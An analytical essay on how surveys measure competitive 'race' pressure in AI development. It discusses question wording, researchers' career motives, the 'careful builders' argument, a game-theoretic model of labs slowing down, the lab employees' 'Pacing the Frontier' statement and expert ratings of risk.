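A question about an AI "race" suggests that there is a finishing line and that going faster is the way to reach it first. Someone who thinks AI development will go on indefinitely can't say who is winning without accepting a premise they reject. Reporting can also introduce the word after a survey is finished. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate a risk labelled "competitive dynamics", although its definition did mention a race. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the study had put "the AI race" among the top five threats to humanity.

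Researchers could estimate the effect of the word "race" by asking a random half of respondents how concerned they are about "the AI race between the United States and China" and the other half about "the AI competition between the United States and China". "Competition" would be a better substitute than "development" because it is closer in meaning to "race". Two countries can develop AI without competing, so replacing "race" with "development" would change the meaning of the question as well as its tone.

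Results from the public might not apply to AI researchers. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. Their estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude (about the difference between one in ten and one in ten million) depending on how they were asked, and were far lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think published AI researchers might show a similar effect, but that their technical training may make it smaller. Expertise could make researchers either less or more sensitive to the word "race". They may have firmer opinions that a single word won't shift, or they may have read so much about the "AI race" that the word brings a particular argument to mind.

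The difference between two survey results shows the effect of wording only if both questions cover the same policy. NDTV reports that 83 percent of Americans favour regulating AI or slowing its pace, according to a survey by the AI Policy Institute, and that 65 percent want US companies to pace development if China won't agree to a common speed. The 18-point difference doesn't measure the effect of mentioning China, because the first question also covers regulation. People who want stricter rules at the current speed could agree with the first question and not with the second.

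A question about "regulating or slowing" AI has two parts, so readers can't be sure what people agreed to. Summaries can create the same problem. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of surveyed AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That majority would include both someone who wants an extra month of testing and someone who wants to close the labs, although the two might strongly disagree about policy.

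Questions about rivals also leave people to guess who the rival is. CSET asked about a greater threat from "foreign adversaries" without naming them. Many readers today would think of China, but one respondent wrote elsewhere in the survey about protecting the country from "non-state and state threats", which would include terrorists. At a frontier lab, "our competitors" might mean a company across the street to one engineer and DeepSeek to another. If both say that competitors make them hurry, we can't tell from their answers whether the pressure is commercial or geopolitical.

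### When one answer sounds better

People also give answers that make them look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. CSET's respondents agreed almost unanimously that they regularly think about the potential consequences of the technology they work on, and 49 percent strongly agreed. Few people would like to tell a researcher that they never consider the consequences of their work, so this agreement is weak evidence that they do. Only 31 percent said that, more than half the time, they knew who was funding their projects. Both answers can be true, because an engineer can think about what her software might do without knowing who pays for it.

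This bias could make a survey understate race pressure overall but exaggerate how much of it is geopolitical. Staff at a lab known for caution may not want to admit that they rushed a release, and those who do admit it may prefer to blame competition from China.

A list experiment can reduce the bias by letting people report something embarrassing without individually admitting to it. A random half of respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and say only how many are true. The other half do the same with a list that adds "My team shortened a safety test because of a rival." If the average is 1.9 in the first group and 2.1 in the second, the difference of 0.2 suggests that 20 percent of respondents were on a team that shortened a test because of a rival.

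The drawback is that the method needs far more people than a direct question. Suppose 100 lab employees see each list and their answers have a standard deviation of one statement. The 95 percent margin of error is then

1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.28

That is 28 percentage points, so this survey couldn't distinguish 20 percent from zero. Because frontier-lab staff are hard to recruit, carefully worded direct questions will often be more practical.

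### Rewriting a question about race pressure

An example of a bad survey question for frontier-lab staff is "Are you worried that the dangerous AI race with China and other rivals is forcing your lab to cut corners on safety and release models too early?"

Judith might say yes because she is worried about China, or because her lab released its last model too early in order to beat a company in San Francisco. A colleague might say no because he sees no race, because he thinks the testing was adequate, or because he doesn't want to criticise his employer. The words "dangerous" and "forcing" also make it fairly clear which answer the researcher asking the question expects.

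These three questions would be more useful:

1. "Which organisations, if any, do you expect to release a model at least as capable as your lab's best within the next six months?"
2. "Before your team's last model release, was the safety testing shorter than planned, as long as planned, or longer?"
3. "If every lab had to do the same amount of safety testing, how many weeks would you have wanted before that release?"

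The first question is about who people's rivals are, and it doesn't call anything a race. The second is about something that happened, and each answer is easy to give. The third describes a world where extra caution wouldn't put the lab behind. ESPAI's question on pace similarly has respondents assume that every project changes speed together.

Researchers would still need to test the questions before using them. AI Impacts asks trial respondents to take its survey while saying aloud what they think each question means. Doing the same here might reveal that some engineers count only tests for dangerous capabilities as "safety testing", while others include ordinary checks for bugs.

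Suppose Judith names two American companies, says that testing lasted the planned four weeks, and says she would have wanted eight. The second answer alone would suggest that rivals had no effect. Together with the third, it suggests that the lab may have allowed for competition when it planned the testing. But she might also have said eight because it sounds responsible. To account for that, the researchers could ask a random half of respondents the third question and ask the rest how many weeks they would have wanted given what rival labs were actually doing. The difference between the two averages would show the effect of rivals, as long as the wish to sound careful raised both equally.

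## What draws people to frontier labs

Judith, the invented engineer, joined a frontier lab for its computing power. In CSET's survey of AI researchers about their careers, more of them cared about pay, colleagues or interesting problems than computing power. But CSET didn't target frontier-lab staff, and none of the studies discussed here surveyed a representative sample of those staff about why they joined.

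At least eight things might attract someone to a lab. The table gives an answer that would point fairly clearly to each.

| Attraction | An answer that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Pay and equity | "I'd have stayed at my university if it had matched the offer." |
| Computing power | "I'd have stayed if the university had found me a few thousand of the latest chips." |
| Colleagues | "I followed my old supervisor here, and I'd follow her again." |
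| Interesting problems | "I'd do this research anywhere that let me." |
| Standing in the field | "I wanted my name on a model that everyone has heard of." |
| Influence over safety | "I'd leave if my team lost its say over when a model is ready." |
| Belief in the company's mission | "I turned down more money from a lab whose aims I don't share." |
| National purpose | "I wouldn't do the same work for a foreign company." |

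Real answers are usually less clear. Someone who says "I wanted to work on the most important problem of our time with the best people" could have been drawn by the problem, the people, the mission or the prestige.

### What recent PhDs want from a job

For *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot surveyed people who had written AI dissertations at top-ranked US programmes between 2014 and 2018. They identified nearly 3,500 such people, found email addresses for 2,325, and received 254 completed surveys between November 2019 and January 2020, an 11 percent response rate.

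Respondents cared most about opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, freedom to pursue their research interests, and interesting technical challenges. Between 64 and 70 percent called each of these extremely important in a job. About half said the same of location, salary and the chance to have a positive social impact. Access to computing power and data ranked near the bottom, along with family considerations.

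CSET's list had no option for standing in the field, influence over safety, an employer's mission or national purpose. Someone who cared about safety or the mission could have chosen social impact, but so could someone who wanted to improve cancer screening. "Growth" is vague too, since it might mean promotion to one person and learning to another.

Computing power may matter more than this ranking suggests, because people choosing between two jobs care about how the jobs differ. Suppose Judith scores a lab and a university on each attraction. The lab's overall pull is

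w₁(L₁ − U₁) + w₂(L₂ − U₂) + …

where w is how much she cares about an attraction, L is the lab's score and U is the university's. She cares three times as much about colleagues as about computing power, but gives both employers 4 out of 5 for colleagues. For computing power, she gives the lab 5 and the university 2. Colleagues therefore add 3 × 0 = 0 to the lab's pull, while computing power adds 1 × 3 = 3. If a survey asked Judith what matters most in a job, she would truthfully say colleagues, even though she took this job for the computers.

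The PhDs' opinions of typical jobs followed a similar pattern. They liked academia most for its colleagues, technical challenges and research freedom. In their view, large companies' biggest advantages over academia were pay and access to computing power and data. This suggests that pay and computing power are the most likely reasons for choosing a large company over a university, although neither was among the four things respondents valued most. But a frontier lab isn't a typical large company, and people who want to study the most capable models may also find the most interesting problems there.

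Aiken and colleagues also asked respondents how they had chosen where to work after the PhD. Social impact seemed to matter less in that choice than in what they said would make a future job attractive. People may compromise on their ideals when they choose a real job. But the question format may also explain the difference, since respondents rated every factor for the future job and could pick only five for the past one.

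Some of their reasons had nothing to do with AI, such as location, which 63 percent picked. Among PhDs working in the United States, 61 percent of international PhDs picked salary, compared with 41 percent of US citizens. Immigration concerns were picked by 44 percent of international PhDs and no US citizens. An employer that can arrange a visa may therefore attract someone who would have been just as happy elsewhere.

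Researchers who study scientists' careers can test which motives affect where scientists want to work. In 2010 Roach and Sauermann studied the "taste for science" of PhD students choosing between academia and industry, which includes a liking for independence, publishing and recognition from other scientists. Researchers can ask students how much they value each of these and which career they prefer, then see whether the first answers predict the second. If every student values independence equally, that value can't explain why some prefer a company and others a university.

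To apply this method to frontier labs, a survey would have to include people who turned down a lab's offer as well as people who accepted one. Suppose 90 percent of both groups cared about interesting problems, while 60 percent of those who accepted and only 20 percent of those who declined cared about computing power. Computing power would then be a much better candidate for what draws people to the labs, because interest in the problems wouldn't distinguish the two groups. A survey of current staff alone would miss this difference.

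### Pay, computing power and leaving academia

In 2022 CSET surveyed AI researchers on whether a shortage of computing power holds them back, and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built its sample. The team listed 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and added 3,894 industry researchers found through LinkedIn. In total, 410 people completed the survey and another 123 answered part of it, a response rate below 2 percent if the team wrote to everyone on both lists. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in academia and 29 percent in industry.

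Ninety percent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant recent project. Only 52 percent said the same about large amounts of computing power, and 51 percent about unique data. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy computing power first. A lack of data or researchers had led them to reject or abandon projects more often than a lack of computing power had. Still, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing power.

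If talent matters this much to a project, skilled colleagues may be one of a lab's main attractions. But researchers who credit talent for a success are partly crediting themselves. CSET gave a similar warning about its respondents' separate prediction that algorithms would matter more in future and computing power less. Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the report, quotes CSET as saying that this might reflect researchers' tendency to find new ideas more interesting than brute force.

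Academics and industry researchers gave surprisingly similar answers. Academics spent less on computing power but reported about as many hours of use on graphics processors, the chips that run most AI experiments, possibly because they used cheaper, slower models. More academics than industry researchers said their computing needs had outgrown their access over the past two years, but they weren't significantly more worried that a shortage of computing power would limit their contribution in the next decade.

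According to CSET, most academics did not name computing power as a major reason they might leave for industry. Gilbert + Tobin reports that 35 percent named computing power and 70 percent named better pay.

These percentages come from people who were still at a university, so they may miss those who had already left for better pay or more computing power. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two of the researchers gave a related explanation, that academics with little computing power have already settled into subfields and projects that don't need much. One respondent had deliberately chosen such projects and thought there were enough of them for several lifetimes.

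Heavy users of computing power were more worried than other respondents about running short of it, and more likely to call it an important factor in leaving academia. Labs that train very large models will often want to hire these people. Suppose 20 of every 100 academics are heavy users, and 14 of those 20 would leave for more computing power, along with 21 of the other 80. A survey would show 35 percent of all academics willing to leave for this reason, but the share among heavy users would be 70 percent. Judith's reason for joining could therefore be unusual among AI researchers overall but common at frontier labs.

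CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the project's public archive, dates the fieldwork to June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Academics who were satisfied with their computing resources then may have become less satisfied since.

The financial attraction of industry has grown. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked published papers to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. Between 2001 and 2019, the share working in industry rose from 48 to 68 percent. The annual pay gap between the best-paid 1 percent in industry and the best-paid 1 percent in academia grew from about $294,000 in 2001 to about $1.5 million in 2021, after adjusting for inflation.

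Researchers who moved permanently to industry saw their earnings rise by 63 percent relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65 percent fewer papers a year, a large loss for anyone with a strong taste for science. For some, the standing gained from working on a famous product may have made up for that loss.

These records can't show why anyone moved. Akcigit and colleagues note that AI research came to depend on huge datasets and specialised hardware that few universities can afford. Someone who left a university for the hardware would still get the pay rise, and so would look the same in the data as someone who left for the money. Young researchers joining firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees also drove the increase in moves, and OpenAI and Anthropic were too young to be among those firms.

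Some researchers may have joined companies as a second choice because they couldn't find a good academic post. In the survey of recent PhDs, 80 percent had been interested in a US academic career when they started their doctorates, and 75 percent would still consider a job in academia. Policymakers often blame shortages of AI teaching staff on companies poaching professors and on PhDs losing interest in academia. CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* points out that this explanation assumes AI experts are choosing to give up academic jobs.

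### What lab staff have said

There is much less evidence from people at the labs. Seven of the people Field and colleagues interviewed were from frontier labs, but the interviews were about automating AI research and touched on motives only incidentally. The lab researchers who spoke of "deep believers" leaving universities were describing a group, and we don't know how many of these researchers would have given belief as their own main reason for joining a lab.

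A larger number of lab employees have signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user's copy of the signatory list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 people as of 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Seventy of them left a comment. The signatures don't show whether these people became worried about AI before or after they joined. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, so a survey of lab staff would probably need to promise anonymity too.

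Anthropic tries to learn candidates' motives before hiring them. Every candidate has a culture interview that includes a question about putting the mission above the future share price, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. This account of his doubts is second-hand, but he has little to gain from inventing them, since they reflect badly on his own recruitment.

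The interview makes later surveys of Anthropic's staff harder to interpret. Candidates can guess which answer the company prefers, so the company will tend to hire people who believe in the mission and people who are good at sounding as if they do. If 95 percent of the staff then said the mission mattered more to them than the shares, the result would partly reflect the hiring process.

High pay makes it even harder to tell who believes in the mission. The Next Web argues that once every lab can pay millions, pay no longer distinguishes people, and nobody can check how strongly they believe. If two labs offer Judith the same money, she has to choose between them on other grounds, but pay may still be why she's choosing between labs rather than universities.

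These surveys provide little evidence on whether people join frontier labs to help their country. The surveys of PhDs and academics didn't offer it as a possible reason for choosing an employer, and CSET's question about foreign threats was about defence contracts. Some lab staff may well have joined to help the United States stay ahead of China, but no one seems to have measured how many.

### "Better built by careful people"

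Some people say they work at a lab because they are afraid of what it is building. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI soon, whatever I do.
2. It will be safer if careful people build it.
3. This lab is more careful than its rivals and will stay that way.
4. If I join, the outcome will be safer.

Someone who joins for this reason is responding to the race, even if she wishes it would stop, because this reason would no longer apply if nobody else were trying to build advanced AI. Other safety motives don't depend on rivals. For example, an engineer might join because she wants to make the lab's models safer, whether or not another company is close behind.

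The first premise is plausible for any one engineer, because the industry wouldn't stop if she stayed away, but it is less convincing for engineers as a group. If thousands of people each join because the others will build AI anyway, their joining is part of the reason it gets built. Similarly, founders who wanted to reduce the risks of AI may have done some good, but they also created three competing companies. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that the founders of each of the three leading AI companies were motivated in part by reducing large-scale risks from AI.

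Careful people help only if they know how to make the technology safer. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects 11 experts' answers on whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also advance AI's capabilities. One said there was currently no plan for keeping advanced AI from destroying the world. If that is right, careful builders might fail in the same way as careless ones, only a little later. Another thought the considerations on each side were comparable in size. The experts were giving advice and may not work at labs themselves, but their disagreement shows that people who share the fear needn't accept the argument.

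The third premise is hard for a company under pressure to satisfy. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* cites OpenAI's Charter, which warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI has since become one of the main competitors. Lab staff interviewed by Field and colleagues described workplaces focused on rapid progress, with massive commercial incentives. A lab can also change as it grows. If Amodei's reported doubts are justified, Anthropic's newer staff may care less about its original purpose than its founders do.

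The fourth premise is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let s be the chance that the careful lab develops advanced AI first, and let c and r be the chances of catastrophe if the careful lab or a rival does so. The overall chance of catastrophe is

s·c + (1 − s)·r

Suppose a lab has a 30 percent chance of being first, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is first and 20 percent if a rival is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 17 percent. If a hundred careful engineers join and raise the lab's chance of being first to 32 percent, the overall chance falls to 16.8 percent. But if their work also makes every lab hurry, and this adds 0.3 points, the overall chance becomes 17.1 percent, slightly higher than before they joined.

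Suppose the hundred engineers also make the lab's own work safer, so that c falls from 10 to 9 percent. The overall chance then drops to about 16.5 percent, or 16.8 percent with the extra haste, so they have done some good. In this example, the engineers need to change how the lab builds AI as well as help it win. The argument is therefore stronger for someone joining a safety team with real authority than for someone hired to make training faster.

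An engineer might reply that she can't be blamed for speeding the lab up, because it would have filled her job anyway. By the same reasoning, she can't take credit for helping it win. Her effect is the difference between what she does and what the person hired in her place would have done. That difference could be large if she would raise the alarm about a dangerous model and the other person wouldn't.

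80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* describes jobs at these companies as often offering great potential for career growth, and many of them as ways to reduce the chance of catastrophe. Someone who takes one may get both, so the choice alone doesn't show which she wanted. Her belief that the job reduces risk could be her real reason for joining, even if it is wrong, or a convenient justification for a job she wanted anyway.

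### Separating fear of the race from career interest

A vignette experiment could distinguish between the two. Researchers would describe a job offer to people with the skills to work at a frontier lab, keeping the pay, computing power and job title constant. They would randomly vary whether other companies are close to building the same system and whether the job includes a say in safety decisions. The table shows invented results for the share who would accept.

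| | A say in safety | No say in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are close | 60% | 35% |
| Nobody else is trying | 40% | 35% |

Here, a say in safety raises acceptance by 25 points when rivals are close and by 5 points when there are none. We would expect this 20-point difference if many people believed the argument about careful builders. If people wanted to work on safety regardless of rivals, a say in safety would add about the same amount in both rows. If they cared only about their careers, all four percentages would be similar, unless they thought a say in safety would also help them get promoted.

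With 100 people reading each version, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 19 points, so even 400 respondents would barely be enough. Some respondents would also struggle to imagine a world where nobody else was trying. Researchers could make the second version more believable by saying that every other lab had agreed to pause and that inspectors had confirmed it.

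## Whether researchers want to slow down, and whether they feel able to

Published AI researchers are almost evenly split over whether AI should advance faster or slower. The surveys provide much less evidence about the pace frontier-lab staff would prefer, but more than a thousand of them have signed a statement about the pressure that stops companies from slowing down.

### The pace AI authors would choose

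In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked "What rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They told respondents to "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." The 2023 figures below are based on 675 people's answers and come from *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI*, a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

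| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | — |
| Much faster | 15.6% | — |
| **Slower (both answers)** | 34.7% | 34% |
| **Faster (both answers)** | 38.4% | 34% |

In 2023, respondents who wanted faster progress outnumbered those who wanted slower progress by 3.7 points. The margin of error on that gap is about 6.4 points, so it could be due to chance. By December 2024, the two groups were the same size. The median respondent preferred the current speed in both years.

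The share who wanted "much slower" progress did grow, from about 5 to 9 percent, a larger change than sampling error would usually produce even if only 300 people answered in 2024. The total share who wanted slower progress stayed the same, so perhaps some people who would once have chosen "somewhat slower" now chose "much slower." But ESPAI recruits new respondents for each round, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind.

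AI authors also became more worried about catastrophe between the two rounds, without a matching change in the pace they preferred. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 5 to 10 percent, according to Portfolio. This doubling may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, 47 percent of respondents had already put the chance at 10 percent or more, so only a few more had to do so for the median to reach 10.

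Many AI researchers would rather reduce the risks by other means than slowing down. In 2023, 70 percent thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, but only 35 percent wanted slower progress, so at least 35 percent must have wanted more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. Others think the fears are exaggerated. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55 percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

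The 38 percent who wanted faster progress did not necessarily want a race. The question told respondents to assume that every project would speed up equally, so no company or country would overtake another. Anyone who followed that instruction must have wanted the progress itself, perhaps because they hoped for earlier medical discoveries or a livelier field to work in. Some respondents probably ignored the instruction, but the question gives no way to identify them.

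"Current speed" also means something different in each survey. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. An AI author who chose the current speed in 2023 and still wants that speed might have to choose "slower" in a new survey. If the share choosing "slower" rises in the next round, it could be because AI authors changed their minds or because AI development sped up.

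Recent headlines are hard to compare with ESPAI. The survey reported by Sandle, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development, concerned frontier AI, whereas ESPAI covers all AI progress. Someone could want the largest labs to stop for a year and still want medical imaging to improve as fast as possible. The difference between a third in ESPAI and over half in the survey Sandle reported therefore doesn't show that a fifth of researchers changed their minds. ESPAI also reaches few people at frontier labs, who might have to carry out a slowdown.

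### Two engineers who both want to slow down

Wanting a slowdown is a preference, while feeling unable to slow down is a belief about what would happen if one tried, so a person can have either without the other. An engineer who loves rapid progress may resent having to drop a test because a competitor has announced a release date. Another may want a slower pace but feel no pressure from competitors, because the only obstacle is a manager who ignores her.

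Suppose there are only two labs, and Judith, the invented engineer, works at one of them with a colleague called Omar. Each lab can slow down or keep racing. The table shows how Judith and Omar would each rate the four possible outcomes, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | The rival lab slows down | The rival lab keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Their lab slows down** | Judith 4, Omar 3 | Judith 1, Omar 1 |
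| **Their lab keeps racing** | Judith 3, Omar 4 | Judith 2, Omar 2 |

Judith and Omar would each rather see both labs slow down than both keep racing, so each would choose "slower" in ESPAI. Each also wants their own lab to keep racing if the rival does, because the worst outcome for each is their lab slowing down alone.

They disagree only about what to do if the rival lab slows down. Judith would want their lab to slow down too, while Omar would want it to keep going and pull ahead. Game theorists call Omar's situation a prisoner's dilemma, because he prefers to race whatever the other lab does, even though he would rather both labs slowed down than both raced. Judith's is an assurance game, in which she will cooperate if she is sure the other lab will. Axios's description of the labs as facing a prisoner's dilemma is accurate only if the people running them think like Omar.

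Judith's choice depends on what she expects. Let p be the chance that the rival slows down, and treat the numbers in the table as amounts instead of mere rankings. Slowing down is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to her, or 1 + 3p. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. She therefore wants to slow down only if

1 + 3p > 2 + p

which means that p must be more than one half.

Extra rivals make this much harder. Suppose Judith's lab has four rivals that decide independently, and a single one racing would spoil the slowdown. If she thinks each is 80 percent likely to slow down, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. She would then want her lab to race, even though she wants a slowdown and expects each rival to join one. She would want her lab to slow down only if she thought each rival was at least about 84 percent likely to do so.

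By the same calculation, Omar expects 1 + 2p points from slowing down and 2 + 2p from racing. Racing is one point better however sure he is that the others will slow down. Inspections that proved the rival had slowed down would be enough to get Judith to slow down, but not Omar. He would also need a rule that penalized racing by more than one point.

ESPAI's question can't tell the two apart, because it has everyone change speed together. It compares only the top left of the table with the bottom right. This question would separate them:

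"Suppose independent inspectors confirmed that every other leading lab had slowed down. Would you want your own lab to slow down too, or to keep its present pace?"

Judith would answer "slow down". Omar would answer "keep its present pace" if he were honest, but he might not be, since few people like to admit that they would take advantage of someone else's restraint.

Survey researchers could use the same question to find out which competitors lab staff have in mind. They would ask a random half of lab staff the original question, and ask the other half whether they would slow down if every leading American lab had done so but the leading Chinese labs hadn't. If 70 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second would slow down, competition from China would matter little to most of them. If only 30 percent of the second group would, it would matter a great deal. None of the surveys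 discussed here asked lab staff either version.

### What the lab employees signed

The best-known evidence of race pressure from inside the labs is the July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier". It says that AI could greatly improve the future, but that this isn't guaranteed. It also says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control.

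The statement also says that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. It gives two obstacles: each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself, and the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a deliberate pace for the whole frontier. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

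They don't ask anyone to slow down now. An engineer who thinks the present pace is right could sign because she wants it to be possible to slow down if the pace becomes too fast. Some signatories certainly want more than that, but we can't count every signature as support for "slower" in ESPAI's sense.

The sentence about pressure fits the payoff table well, since it describes a fear of slowing down alone. But Judith and Omar could both sign it, because both have that fear and both would prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. They would disagree later, when the tools existed and someone had to decide whether to comply.

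John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, sounds more like Judith. He wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. If Judith learns that hundreds of people at rival labs also want the option to slow down, she may raise her estimate of p, and even a small increase could change what she wants her own lab to do. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved.

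That suggestion treats the labs as the rivals, but the statement names countries as well as companies. Its request for an international effort suggests that the people who wrote it thought an agreement among American companies wouldn't be enough. They may have had China in mind, though the statement doesn't name it. Someone worried only about rival labs could also have signed the statement, so the signatures can't show how much of the pressure comes from companies and how much from countries.

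The statement also describes pressure on companies and countries rather than on the people who signed it. A researcher on a long-term project may agree that her company is under intense pressure without ever having felt hurried herself. Finding out how many employees feel pressured themselves would require asking them about their own work.

### Why the signatures are not a poll

The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories. Other counts are slightly lower or higher, presumably because people kept adding their names. Several of them are senior, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

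A thousand people signed the statement, compared with the 675 who answered ESPAI's question about pace, and nearly all of the signers work at AI labs, whose staff other surveys struggle to reach. But ESPAI's respondents could choose from five answers, while lab staff could only sign or not sign, so the list of names would be the same even if everyone else at the labs strongly disagreed.

Some people didn't sign the statement for reasons other than disagreeing with it or missing it. They may agree about the pressure but not trust the US government to do anything useful about it, or they may have been undecided.

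Suppose a lab has 4,000 employees and 500 of them signed. The share who agree with the statement could then be anywhere from 12.5 to 100 percent. A small survey would narrow this range a great deal. If researchers picked 200 non-signatories at random, got an answer from each, and found that 30 percent agreed, the estimate for the whole lab would be

0.125 + 0.875 × 0.30 ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent, with a margin of error of about six points. The difficulty would be to get all 200 to answer.

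The same problem makes comparisons between companies unreliable. If one lab supplied more signatures than another, its staff might be more worried, or the people collecting signatures might have known more people there. People also find it hard to ignore a colleague's request, and easier to sign a critical statement once their boss has.

A signature also doesn't show whether the signatory agrees with every part of the statement. An employee who wants better tools for governing AI might sign even if she thinks the sentence about competitive pressure is overstated. A survey that asked about each sentence separately could find, for example, that most signatories wanted the tools but only half thought their own company was unable to slow down alone.

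### Whether a lab could stop by itself

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the pace of AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. He told Reuters that the companies overstate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally, according to the Czech technology site Smartmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*).

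Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about a half. Anyone who believes this might rank the options very differently and prefer slowing down alone to joining the race. If a lab's own work is a large part of the danger, stopping it reduces the danger even if nobody follows. Amodei and Altman may judge that danger to be smaller, or believe that their rivals would quickly do the same work. People who disagree about whether a lab *can* slow down may partly be disagreeing about whether slowing down alone would be worthwhile.

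The companies also have an interest in saying they'd stop if the others did, because they can express concern without changing anything until the others stop. Irving, though, wouldn't have to find the money to keep a lab going while its customers moved elsewhere. The startup founder who told Field and colleagues that holding back a model is expensive was worried instead about investors who must put in billions every year. That pressure might ease if every lab slowed down, but it might not disappear.

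Irving was also one of twelve current and former lab employees in video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2026. According to Smartmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

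These people agree that the danger is serious but have drawn different conclusions about what to do. The series can't show how common their views are. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that those who agreed to take part mostly had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. It had also published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded, and those 12 may not represent the views of the whole group.

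Anthropic's handling of the METR report suggests how competitive pressure can affect a company's conduct. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how fast its AI development was going. The company then removed the most important evidence from the published report. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research.

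This happened less than two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. A company can, without contradiction, want everyone to slow down and refuse to help its rivals in the meantime. But the only evidence for Anthropic's reason is its own statement, and a company might also keep such data private because it is embarrassing. Critics quoted in the same article questioned how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. McCandlish spoke of competitors in general, which could include Chinese developers as well as American ones.

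People like Judith would support a slowdown if they could be confident that the other labs had slowed down too, but labs have commercial reasons to hide the evidence that would convince them. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. If inspectors could see the data without passing it on to competitors, people like Judith might get the assurance they need without Anthropic having to give up its secrets.

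### How risk experts rate the race

In their 2025 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked people who study or manage AI risks how much harm "competitive dynamics", their name for the race, would do over the following five years. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so it included events far less severe than extinction.

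Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts rated the severity of competitive dynamics at 3.49 out of 5 on average. This was the highest of the 24 risks, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6).

In a second scenario, where companies and governments made practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7 percent. The table compares this with two other risks.

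| Risk | Business as usual | With practical efforts | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Competitive dynamics started lower than the other two risks but fell by a larger proportion. Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk which starts higher has more room to fall, but that can't explain this difference. The experts may have thought that governments can do more to relieve the pressure on labs to race than to address dangerous abilities that appear as AI systems grow. But the description of the second scenario was deliberately brief, so one expert may have imagined an international treaty while another imagined better testing.

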